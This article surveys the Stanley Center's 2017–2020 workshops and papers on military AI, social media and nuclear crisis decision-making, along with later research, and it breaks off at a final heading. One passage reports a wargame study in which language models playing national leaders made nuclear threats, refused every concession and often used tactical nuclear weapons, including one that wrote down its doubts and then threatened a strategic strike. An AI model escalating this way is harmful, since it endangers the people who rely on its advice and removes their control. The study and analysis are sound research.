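# The Stanley Center for Peace and Security on AI, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Command and Control

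## The Stanley Center, its workshops and the terms of the debate

The Stanley Center for Peace and Security is a private, nonpartisan organisation in Muscatine, Iowa. It brings together officials, researchers and people from industry to address nuclear weapons, climate change and mass violence. Between 2017 and 2020, the Center and several partners held workshops on whether new information technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), could make nuclear war more likely. Security researchers had only begun to study that question. The papers that followed cover military AI, social media during a nuclear crisis, and hotlines between the leaders of nuclear-armed states.

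### Origin, money and method

Max and Betty Stanley founded the organisation in 1956 as the Stanley Foundation. The Stanley Center's *Local Commitment* recounts that they deliberately based it in Muscatine, Iowa, the home of Max Stanley's two companies. According to the Stanley Center (2019), he created the foundation because he believed in the promise of the United Nations. A workshop at UN headquarters fits that belief.

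The foundation took its present name on 11 November 2019, partway through the technology projects. Keith Porter, the president who announced the change, told WVIK, a public radio station in the region, that people heard "foundation" and assumed the organisation just passed out grants. The Stanley Center calls itself an "endowed, private operating foundation", which means that it has invested money of its own and spends it mainly on its own programmes, which it runs alone or with partners. Outside funders also pay for some projects. The Swiss government paid for the 2019 workshop at the UN, and the MacArthur Foundation, a large US grant-maker, paid for the one at Stanford the same year.

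The Center remains active in 2026, and the founding family still helps govern it. In July the Stanley Center (2026) published a tribute to Jane Stephenson, the founders' daughter and the Center's last link to the 1956 board, who had died in April.

The Stanley Center works mostly by convening people and commissioning papers. Its *Our Approach* also lists fellowships and support for journalists, and says that the staff never set an agenda alone but look for common ground among the people they invite. At the long-running Strategy for Peace Conference, for example, experts meet in roundtables and try to agree on group recommendations, according to the Center's *Sparks 2022* (2022).

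Anyone quoting these publications has to check whose view they give. A commissioned paper gives its author's view. A workshop summary gives one writer's account of a discussion among mostly unnamed participants, and the phrase "participants agreed" can hide a good deal of disagreement. The Center's own staff are credited with writing fairly little of the text on AI.

### The workshops and publications, 2017 to 2020

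The series began with social media. In October 2017, at the 58th Strategy for Peace Conference in Virginia, the foundation held a roundtable on how a nuclear crisis might play out when leaders, voters and foreign propagandists use the same networks. Devon Terrill, who was on the foundation's staff, describes the guests in *The Stanley Foundation examines nuclear risk in a changing media ecosystem* as nuclear weapons experts, political psychologists and digital media experts. The resulting brief, the Stanley Foundation's *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2019), acknowledges that it raises more questions than it answers, and much of it is a list of research topics.

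The Center turned to military AI in August 2019, when it held a two-day workshop at UN headquarters in New York with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. The participants were experts from governments, industry, universities and research institutes. The organisers credited two Swiss foreign ministry officials, Reto Wollenmann and Beatrice Müller, with intellectual guidance throughout. The UN office published the workshop summary and commissioned papers as *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The cover has the date of the workshop, but the office lists the publication date as 3 June 2020.

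| Person | Affiliation at the time | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Loehrke | Stanley Center, program officer for nuclear weapons | Co-signed the foreword to the AI volume; co-edited the 2020 book on social media |
| Melanie Sisson | Stimson Center, nonresident fellow | Wrote the summary of the UN workshop |
| Jennifer Spindel | University of New Hampshire, assistant professor of political science | Wrote the introduction comparing the commissioned papers |
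| Paul Scharre | Center for a New American Security, Washington | Wrote the paper giving a US perspective |
| Vadim Kozyulin | PIR Center, Moscow | Wrote the paper giving a Russian perspective |
| Wu Jinhuai | China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | Wrote the paper giving a Chinese perspective |

Spindel's introduction contains most of the volume's discussion of strategic stability. It combines a summary of Scharre, Kozyulin and Wu with Spindel's own reasoning, so the three do not necessarily share every claim in it.

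Two months later, on 21 and 22 October 2019, the Center helped to organise a workshop at Stanford University on communication between leaders in a nuclear crisis. Before the Center joined the effort, Technology for Global Security, a Californian non-profit, and the Nautilus Institute, a research group on security in Asia and the Pacific, had held meetings with other partners in October 2018 and January 2019. The idea of a radically simple hotline came from the second meeting, and the Stanford workshop refined it. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation hosted the workshop under the Chatham House Rule, which allows those present to repeat what they heard but not who said it. Staff of the three organisers, the Nautilus Institute, the Stanley Center and Technology for Global Security, wrote the report, *Last Chance* (2020). It is one of the few texts in the series that name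 the Center as an author. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Last Chance*, a web page about the same event, lists that institute among the hosts because Technology for Global Security has since taken that name.

Most of the results came out in the first half of 2020. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, published Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke's *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2020), a book on the 2017 theme that grew out of two workshops. Hoover's donors, including the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation, supported the publication. The Stanley Center's *Three Tweets To Midnight* (2020) records an invitation-only online event on 29 April, where two contributors to the book, Rose McDermott of Brown University and Kristin Ven Bruusgaard of the University of Oslo, presented their chapters. The hotline report followed on 14 May and the AI volume on 3 June.

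### After 2020

The closest thing to a follow-up was a conference on emerging technology and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, held on 26 to 28 September 2022 at Wilton Park, a British venue for diplomatic meetings. The Center organised it with Wilton Park and King's College London, and the MacArthur Foundation again supported it. The agenda covered AI alongside biotechnology, cyber operations and space. Wilton Park's provisional programme, *Emerging technologies and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2022), lists Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations to introduce AI to a non-technical audience. A session scheduled for the next morning was about how AI, machine learning and other technologies were affecting stability in a crisis. Wollenmann, from the Swiss side of the 2019 project, is also on the programme.

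A search found no later Stanley Center work devoted to AI and nuclear weapons. The Center held a workshop on auditing risk reduction in June 2023, and its current programme leans towards older tools. The Stanley Center's *Nuclear Weapons* warns that states are applying emerging technologies in ways that intensify risk, but the projects it lists cover subjects such as the US and Russian risk reduction centres, the agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and an oral history of the field. One fellowship includes people who work on technology policy. On this evidence, the Center published on AI and nuclear weapons only during a short period that ended in 2020, followed by one broader conference in 2022.

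### How a warning becomes a decision

The 2019 and 2020 papers are written for readers who know how nuclear forces work. The basic concept is deterrence, in which a state refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation to harm it more than the attack would benefit it. This works only if the victim could still strike back after a nuclear attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. States usually rely on submarines for this because an attacker cannot easily find them.

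Surviving weapons are no use if nobody can order their launch. The people, procedures, sensors and links that carry warnings in and orders out go by the name of nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. In outline, a warning travels like this:

1. **Sensor.** Satellites pick up the heat of a rocket launch, and radars later track the missile itself.
2. **Assessment.** Officers judge whether the signal is real, how many missiles there are and where they are going. Together with the sensors, this is early warning.
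3. **Leader.** Advisers brief the person with authority over nuclear weapons, in most nuclear states a single political leader, who chooses to retaliate, to wait or to do nothing.
4. **Order.** Staff turn the choice into a coded message and send it by several routes, in case an attack has cut some of them.
5. **Forces.** Crews check that the message is genuine and carry it out.

In practice, US nuclear command and control consists of more than 200 separate systems across different agencies and military branches, according to a presentation at the Stanford workshop. Only 102 of them are publicly known. Some also serve conventional forces, so an enemy in a conventional war might attack them for ordinary military reasons and seem to be preparing a nuclear strike. The United States is now replacing much of this equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) observes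 that this effort has received less attention from scholars and policymakers than the new missiles, submarines and bombers.

NC3 has to meet two demands at once. According to Spindel, states want assurance that their weapons will always fire when ordered and never fire unless the launch is intentional. Each demand is easy enough to meet on its own. Locks, codes and requirements for additional people to consent help prevent an unintended launch, but each can also fail or delay a genuine order. Authorizing a submarine captain in advance to fire if contact with the capital is lost helps ensure that the weapons can be used, but it could lead to a launch that no leader chose. This is an example of predelegation, which means granting launch authority in advance to a subordinate or a machine.

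Short warning times make the trade-off worse. Spindel notes that a nuclear-armed missile can reach its target in as little as eight minutes. That figure fits a missile fired from nearby, such as from a submarine off the coast; an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour. According to the Stanley Foundation's 2017 roundtable brief, a leader would have four minutes or less to decide in some scenarios. The two figures may not describe the same attack, but if they did, and the leader took four minutes to decide, four minutes would remain for detection, assessment, briefing, transmission and launch.

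How much this matters depends on what a state thinks it could lose by waiting. A government confident in its second-strike capability can wait until the warheads land, find out what happened and respond later. One that fears losing its missiles or command links may adopt launch on warning, which allows it to retaliate after sensors detect an attack but before the attack arrives. This protects the missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but a false alarm could start a war. Paul Davis, whom *Last Chance* cites, argues that the shortage of time is more a policy choice than a technical problem, because states could agree in advance to step back from launch on warning and give their leaders longer to decide. The argument is persuasive for a state whose submarines are safe at sea, but less so for one with a small arsenal that an opponent might destroy in a single strike.

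### Two kinds of stability

"Stability" has several meanings in this literature. Spindel uses one from a 2013 volume edited by the defence strategist Elbridge Colby, in which a situation is strategically stable if war occurs only when one side truly seeks it, and not through accident or misperception. This standard is demanding because two states with every reason to avoid war still fail to meet it if a faulty radar or a misread exercise could drag them in.

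Crisis stability is narrower, meaning the absence of strong pressure to strike first during a confrontation. The pressure grows when each side believes that its own weapons, or the links that control them, might not survive the other's first strike. Counterforce targeting, which means aiming at an opponent's nuclear forces and command links rather than its cities, therefore tends to make a crisis more dangerous, even when planners only want to limit damage to their own country. A false alarm is bad for strategic stability at any time, but it is much more likely to be believed in a crisis, when both sides already expect an attack.

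### AI that advises and AI that acts

According to Sisson's summary of the UN workshop, participants wanted to distinguish machine-assisted decision making from machine autonomy. In the chain from sensor to forces, an AI system that advises might sort satellite images, flag an unusual movement of missiles or rank a leader's options, and a person then decides what to do. An AI system that acts carries out a step itself. If nobody has to approve that step, there is no human in the loop, and whoever switched the system on has predelegated the decision to it.

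The same Stanford presentation estimated that about 39 percent of the systems in US NC3 were possible candidates for AI. That figure comes from a workshop talk and should be treated with some caution, but *Last Chance* gives concrete examples: recognising images, transcribing speech, detecting weak signals in noise, and choosing targets as weather and expected casualties change. The Institute for Security and Technology's later *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* groups the possible uses into strategic warning, adaptive targeting and decision support. Armed forces already use advisory systems of this kind in conventional war. The institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025) cites Israel's Gospel, which processes battlefield data and recommends tactical steps.

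Governments have found it easier to rule out AI that acts than AI that informs decisions. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus behind that position. But a rule about launch doesn't cover the steps before the decision. A leader with four minutes to decide has little chance to check a machine's assessment. A human still makes the decision, but how much judgment goes into it depends on what the machine reported and how much the people in the room have learned to trust it.

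## How military AI could lead to nuclear escalation

An AI system inside NC3 could mislead the people who rely on it. Military AI outside NC3 could also make nuclear war more likely if it led a government to believe that its own submarines and missiles were no longer safe from attack. The 2019 papers describe both dangers mostly by analogy, because nobody had seen a modern AI system used in a nuclear crisis. Their evidence comes from air defence, stock trading, an experiment with a robot and a few Cold War scares.

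### Machines that fail in war

*Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre 2019) gives the fullest account of how these systems fail. It starts with brittleness, which means that a system does well under familiar conditions but fails suddenly when they change. For example, an early version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, reportedly played badly when the size of the board changed.

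Developers find such weaknesses by testing. When Scharre wrote, Waymo's self-driving cars had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads, and the company was simulating another 10 million every day. Armed forces can't do equivalent testing because wars are rare, exercises only resemble them, and a real enemy will try to confuse the system. Spindel adds that nuclear decisions offer even less to learn from, because the nuclear states have tested missiles, submarines and aircraft for decades but have never fought a nuclear war with them.

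Scharre doubts that keeping a human in the loop is a sufficient safeguard. In 2003 US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British aircraft, killing both crew, and a few days later an American one, killing its pilot. Scharre writes that humans were in the loop and failed to stop the launches, which makes this a case of automation bias. Spindel's account points to predelegation instead, stressing that a Patriot in automated mode can fire without human interaction. The two accounts may be compatible, since an operator with only seconds to stop a launch is in the loop but has little real control.

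Scharre also cites an experiment in which people followed a robot the wrong way through a smoke-filled building, even after hearing that the robot was broken. But an evacuation drill is very different from a bunker staffed by trained officers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) cites better evidence from Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. In a monitoring task, participants given a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

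Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, expects the problem to change with experience. In his model, people at first trust a new technology more than it deserves. After some accidents and disappointments they trust it too little, even as it improves, and their expectations match its performance only later. Automation bias is therefore most dangerous when armed forces field a system early. Too little trust is also dangerous, because an officer might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm.

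This is plausible for most military software. It is harder to apply to nuclear warning, because watch officers may never see a real attack. They can learn from experience how often the system raises false alarms, but not how it behaves during an attack.

### What an alarm is worth

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported that five US intercontinental missiles were on their way. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off cloud tops. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought five missiles was an oddly small number for the start of a nuclear war, and he reported a malfunction. Oko did not use machine learning, and Scharre fears that an officer facing a more complex and opaque system would find it harder to do what Petrov did. Spindel, however, thinks it possible that an AI system would have flagged the five missiles as an anomaly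 for humans to investigate.

Petrov also had statistics on his side, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each time a warning system checks for missiles, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 1,000,000. The system detects 99 percent of real attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm in 1 check out of 10,000. In 100 million checks there would be 100 attacks, which would set off 99 correct alarms, and about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is then

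99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 percent. The system is very accurate by most standards, and yet about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to a tenth of what it was, an alarm would still mean an attack only about 9 percent of the time.

The initial estimate of the chance of an attack matters just as much. If leaders in a crisis put it at 1 in 1,000, the same alarm from the original system raises it to about 91 percent. That reasoning is sound if the crisis really has made an attack so likely, but if fear has inflated the initial estimate, the leaders will be nearly certain of an attack that isn't happening.

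Bad data can also make a threat look greater than it is. In the 1980s the Soviet intelligence programme RYaN tracked supposed signs of a coming US attack, such as the amount of blood in blood banks and the movements of national leaders. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), Soviet officials fed its computer program selective data that tended to confirm their existing views of US aggressiveness. The program's output contributed to a scare in 1983, when Moscow put nuclear forces on higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

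A separate sensor that confirms the alarm would help a great deal, provided the two sensors can't fail for the same reason. If one AI model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw could produce two alarms that seemed to confirm each other. Participants in the UN workshop had a related worry that linking several AI systems could make malfunctions in command and control harder to identify, according to the summary published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

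### Decisions made too early or too fast

A system can also start a war while working exactly as its designers intended. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US leaders decided to attack if the Soviets shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, but they changed their minds when it happened. A machine authorized to carry out the original decision would have attacked. Better engineering doesn't solve this problem, because the mistake is in the instruction. Scharre attributes that mistake to projection bias, the human tendency to mispredict one's own future preferences.

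Scharre takes his examples of speed from finance. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped drive the US stock market down nearly 10 percent within minutes. Two years later, a faulty algorithm at Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $460 million in 45 minutes, more than the firm's entire assets. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too quickly. On one day in 2015, more than 1,200 tripped across several markets. Nobody can suspend a war in this way, so Scharre thinks states would have to build limits into their own systems.

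Trading algorithms could do this damage because their owners had already connected them to the market and let them act alone. The analogy to a "flash war" therefore holds only if governments give machines similar authority, at least over conventional forces. Wu, whose paper appeared under the name of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, expects them to do roughly that. He writes that in cyberspace and electronic warfare, humans can only rely on machines to fight machines, and that once hypersonic weapons and massed attacks by intelligent weapons arrive, autonomous combat "might be the only way out". Wu sees this as the direction of the technology, while Scharre describes a race that would leave every side worse off.

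Kozyulin thinks governments might hand over control to AI without deciding to. As new weapons shorten the time for assessing a threat and software gets better at assessing threats, machines gradually take over the task. He calls such a transfer "purely technical" and "unwitting". He suggests it could begin at the National Defense Operations Center in Moscow, which opened in 2014 and whose software already monitored open sources, simulated world events and prepared recommendations. He expects that as the volume of information grows, people will be tempted to let AI choose the response as well as draft it.

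### Pressure from outside NC3

Kozyulin suggests that fleets of uncrewed vessels like the US Navy's prototype Sea Hunter could one day track missile submarines across the oceans, putting a state's second-strike capability in doubt. Better targeting might also allow precise strikes on command posts and communications, perhaps with low-yield nuclear weapons. Both are forms of counterforce targeting, which puts pressure on a state to use its weapons before it loses them. Spindel notes that even a government that resists this pressure may put more forces on high alert and predelegate launch authority. Those steps make a surprise attack less attractive to the enemy but an accidental or mistaken launch more likely.

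Spindel argues that military AI could lead to escalation even if it doesn't work. Suppose one country's software cannot find its rival's submarines, but the rival believes it can and puts its missiles on alert. The first country sees the alert without understanding the reason, and may raise its own alert level in response. It would struggle to calm the situation, because proving that the software doesn't work would mean revealing a secret military system to an enemy, who might suspect a trick anyway.

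The capability probably doesn't exist for now. Horowitz notes that an attacker can't destroy a mobile missile launcher just by knowing where it is at one moment. The attacker has to track every launcher at once, pass the locations to its strike forces and hit the launchers before they move. At sea, small drones have little power and communication under water is difficult, so following a missile submarine in real time would take a huge number of sensors and advances in much more than AI. These limits are good reasons for a government to stay calm, but they address Spindel's argument only if the government believes they exist.

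Horowitz expects states with a secure second-strike capability to have little interest in risky uses of AI. He expects more vulnerable states, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. This prediction comes from theory, and he acknowledges that there isn't yet evidence to test it.

Kozyulin expects countries that lag in military AI to look for ways to compensate, as Russia did in response to American missile defence. He describes Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a warhead of up to 100 megatons against ports and coastal cities, as an "asymmetric" response.

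Rivalry could also lead governments to field systems before they are ready. Scharre worried that each side would shorten its testing to get ahead, leaving everyone with unreliable weapons, though he did not think that military spending on AI in 2019 amounted to an arms race. But Horowitz argues that armed forces want their systems to work, and that the difficulty of validating AI has been a major obstacle to its adoption by the US military. He thinks the danger is greatest when enthusiasm gets a system deployed before engineers have solved its reliability problems.

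### Did the three authors agree?

Spindel writes that Scharre, Kozyulin and Wu all reject letting AI make launch decisions and see promise in AI for early warning, but their papers don't support this. Wu discusses neither subject. He comes closest when he says, in general terms, that human soldiers remain the ultimate decision makers and that the hardest problem in combining people with machines is making sure a person can take over at any time.

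Kozyulin, by contrast, writes that letting AI help assess and respond to threats would increase the risk of unintended conflict. He mentions research by two Russian military institutes in which air and missile defences became twice as effective when they worked closely with early-warning systems, but that finding concerns shooting missiles down and is little evidence of whether an alarm is true.

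Scharre comes closest to the position Spindel describes. He writes that if AI could give accurate warning of a surprise attack, states might stop attempting one. But he also says there isn't enough data on such rare events to know what really indicates an attack, which suggests that AI couldn't give such warning.

All three worry about losing human control, so it is fair to infer that they oppose letting AI make launch decisions. Their work does not support the inference that they share an optimism about early warning. Spindel may have drawn on remarks at the workshop or in correspondence, but anyone who cites the volume as evidence that American, Russian and Chinese experts agreed on early warning is relying on Spindel's account.

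### The case for more time

Spindel argues that if AI in early-warning systems processes sensor data faster and better, a leader has more of the missile's flight time left to decide how to respond. In another invented example, if officers need three minutes to assess an eight-minute attack and software lets them do it in one, the leader gains two minutes. Horowitz makes the same argument and adds that the extra time could reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false warning.

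The leader gets those minutes only if the officers trust the software enough not to spend them rechecking its work, and if planners don't use them to speed up retaliation instead. AI also seems much more promising for recognising rocket launches than for predicting attacks. Recognising a launch means interpreting a physical event, and states test missiles often enough to provide some examples. Predicting an attack from blood banks and leaders' movements is the sort of problem for which Scharre says the data do not exist. Even so, Horowitz notes that developers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated attacks, and that an enemy might try to hack or deceive it.

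### How the claims stand in 2026

Armed forces have adopted AI faster outside NC3 than inside it. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work continues, for example on NC3 cybersecurity. They add that US forces used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the recent operations in Iran. Conventional wartime data is therefore less scarce than in 2019, but data on nuclear attack is as scarce as before. This wartime use also strengthens Shanahan's concern about AI outside NC3, which no rule about nuclear launch covers.

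The 2019 work mostly treated loss of control as something governments would want to avoid. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a government might seek it. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a machine removes the chance to back down, which could make the threat more convincing. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", is a partial precedent. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and it could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

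In the experiments, British respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In some versions President Putin would decide whether to launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically. Among 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed defying the threat, from 10.9 to 20 percent. A second survey of about 1,060 people used less dramatic wording. Respondents again found the automated threat more credible, but automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on their willingness to defy it.

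Unlike the public, the 117 members of Parliament surveyed thought nuclear use equally likely whether or not the threat was automated, at about 39 percent. They were still somewhat less willing to defy the automated threat, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge. Their summary of the study in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) says that automation made the threats more credible, but this holds only for the public and not for the MPs, who are closer to the people who would decide. The survey, which asked about an imaginary war, suggests that the incentive to automate is real but small.

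*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most direct study of how current AI handles escalation. Payne, of King's College London, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

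In 95 percent of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or gestures. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. GPT-5.2 did so in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit.

All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised actions. Payne describes GPT-5.2's two cases as deliberate choices in some footnotes, but says in the main text that they were not. Both accidents were catastrophic partly because GPT-5.2 had already chosen a severe nuclear escalation.

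These figures don't estimate what would happen in a real crisis. The study included few games and no human players in the same scenarios for comparison, and a model may treat a nuclear strike in a game as another move. Payne also acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate because they came with particular scenarios. The models played leaders, but in practice they are more likely to advise people who can refuse the advice.

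In 2019, Scharre described AI as narrow, able to perform only the tasks for which people had programmed or trained it, and expected human intelligence to remain far more flexible for the foreseeable future. Payne's simulations, in which general-purpose models played national leaders from written instructions, show how dated that view has become. AI also advanced faster than experts expected. In a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites, the average AI researcher thought it would take about 45 years for AI to do mathematical research, and it took less than ten.

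General-purpose AI models are still brittle. Tests using only open-ended games would have made GPT-5.2 look cautious, perhaps too cautious, but it was not cautious in games with a deadline. Spindel's remark that an AI system could not mull over a decision and reverse course, as US leaders did over Cuba, also needs revising, because current models can write out their doubts before they act. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underweighting the risks of further escalation, yet it threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn.

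## Information and communication between leaders in a nuclear crisis

A leader's decision in a nuclear crisis depends on news, advisers, public opinion and messages from the other side, as well as on the warning system. Two of the projects that the Stanley Center helped to run dealt with these other influences. *Three Tweets to Midnight* was about whether social media could distort what leaders believe, and *Last Chance* was about how leaders could still reach each other if their normal communications failed.

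### How false information could reach a leader

According to the Stanley Foundation's brief on the 2017 roundtable, a leader is unlikely to suddenly decide to use a nuclear weapon. False information would more probably do harm gradually, by shaping how a leader sees the adversary before a crisis or early in it. Stress then makes that view hard to correct, because people under stress resist information that contradicts their beliefs and consider fewer options.

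There were already some small examples. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, apparently reacting to a false news story that Israel had threatened his country with nuclear weapons, tweeted a reminder that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. In May 2017 hackers reportedly planted inflammatory remarks attributed to the emir of Qatar on the Qatari news agency's site. Qatar denied the remarks, but its neighbours cut diplomatic ties and closed air and land routes. Neither case came close to nuclear war, and the foundation acknowledged that no leader had yet faced a high-stakes security crisis in this media environment.

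The Center, the Hoover Institution and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation took up the theme again at a conference on 7 September 2018, which led to the 2020 book. The book's opening chapter, *Retweets to Midnight* by Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas, imagines the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with social media. Amateur investigators find the Soviet missiles in commercial satellite images and publish the images on 12 October. The images alarm millions of people, while foreign propagandists cast doubt on the evidence. Pentagon officials who want an invasion leak the plan that President Kennedy has rejected, hoping to force him to accept it. Under this pressure, Kennedy might not have been free to choose which of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's letters to answer, a choice that helped end the real crisis.

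The chapter puts the imagined disclosure four days before Kennedy's announcement. In fact, Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October and told the public on 22 October, so the disclosure would have come ten days before his announcement and left him no time to deliberate in secret. But the thought experiment leaves out ways modern technology might have helped. Moscow might not have tried to hide missiles from commercial satellites, and the two leaders would not have had to wait hours for each other's letters. The 2017 brief gives more weight to such benefits. One roundtable participant had used live social media reports to estimate the range of a North Korean missile before it landed.

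Jablanski and colleagues then describe how these conditions could lead to a worse decision. A leader receives more information than anyone can check, and some of it comes from people who want to mislead. In 2018 an estimated 15 percent of Twitter's 335 million or so users were bots, automated accounts that can make a fringe opinion look popular. Overloaded people tend to fall back on fast, intuitive thinking, when a nuclear crisis calls for slow, deliberate thinking. Voters read the same material and may demand action sooner than is wise. The chapter supports this last point with research showing that the public strongly disapproves of leaders who don't respond to a provocation, but that research was about China.

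A government's misleading claims can also constrain or deceive its own leaders. Kelly Greenhill argues in the book that rumours and half-truths are useful for showing resolve but hard to take back, so a government that spreads them may find it humiliating to compromise. Jeffrey Lewis describes how Russian officials came to believe their own side's false story that American missile defence sites in Poland and Romania could hold nuclear missiles, and then repeated it in arms control talks.

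### Why large numbers of deaths may not deter

The book's main psychological argument comes from Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford. Quist, in *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*, notes that the Stanley Foundation commissioned Slovic and Lin's paper for the follow-up conference.

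Slovic and Lin, in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, describe an effect called psychic numbing, in which the first life matters a great deal to people and each further life adds less. If every life counts equally, protecting N lives should be worth N times as much as protecting one. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt loss grew with the square root of the number of deaths. A plan expected to kill 4 million people would then feel only twice as bad as one expected to kill 1 million. In some studies, concern even fell as the numbers grew.

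The laws of war require planners to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. If planners feel too little about the deaths, they can convince themselves that almost any target is acceptable. Slovic and Lin take an example from the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg. The expected death toll of the US nuclear war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961 because hydrogen bombs replaced atomic bombs. According to Ellsberg, nobody had made a new judgment that so much killing was necessary.

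The example also shows that numbing can occur without social media. The claim that social media make it worse, or push leaders into fast thinking, has much less support. Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke call academic studies of the link "few and far between" in the final chapter, *What Can Be Done to Minimize the Effects of the Global Information*. They add that people may think more slowly and carefully when the stakes are high, which would weaken the argument in the crises where it matters most.

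The evidence on persuasion has a similar gap. For her chapter, Kate Starbird mapped more than 1.3 million tweets about NATO and found Russian accounts mixing with anti-NATO groups on both the left and the right. This shows that Russia tried to influence the debate, but not that anyone changed their mind. Ben O'Loughlin, another contributor, doubts that social media persuade people any better than older media did. Social media may simply make existing opinions more visible.

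### The book's remedies

Trinkunas and colleagues make four proposals. One is that governments could regulate the business models of social media companies, since US law makes it hard to regulate speech itself. Governments could, for example, require the companies to show where content comes from. Another is that leaders could have teams beside them to assess information from outside official channels, such as a tweet a president sees minutes before a decision.

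The chapter's other two proposals concern nuclear policy directly. One is to give leaders more time. The United States could stop requiring its forces to be able to launch on warning, scrap its missiles in silos, or move them to mobile launchers. The other is to stop leaving the decision to launch to one person. The chapter cites a proposal by Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman under which the defence secretary would have to certify that a president's launch order is valid, and the attorney general would have to certify that it is legal.

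The nuclear proposals are the most convincing because they would help even if social media has little effect on leaders. Mobile launchers are an awkward choice, however, because the same chapter warns that AI and cheap sensors could reveal their locations, which would bring back the pressure to fire early.

### The argument moves to AI

Slovic and Lin (2026) applied much of the book's argument to AI in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They warned that current AI systems could set off a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information.

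The political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026) suggests in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that an AI adviser might repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". The book's assessment teams might not catch this, because they would check material from outside the official process and an AI briefing could come from inside it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) sees possible benefits in using AI in nuclear forces to predict when equipment needs maintenance and to plan operations, as well as risks that come from the nature of machine learning.

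*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) adds evidence for the psychology. It covers survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which psychic numbing and related effects increased support for nuclear strikes. Even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the projected deaths of US troops rose. This is not an independent test, because Slovic and Rose McDermott co-wrote the paper and had both written chapters of the 2020 book. The participants were also members of the public, not leaders, and the British MPs whom Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed did not react to nuclear threats in quite the same way as the public.

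*Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, recommends that a leader's list of options include "do not launch" in the same format as the strikes, a change that would cost almost nothing. The recommendation is based on related research, which found that many people choose not to launch when a list of responses to a nuclear attack includes that option, but most choose some form of retaliation when it is left out, even if they are uneasy about it. The paper also calls for better crisis communications, partly because AI can now produce deceptions faster than officials can check them.

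### Why communications could fail early

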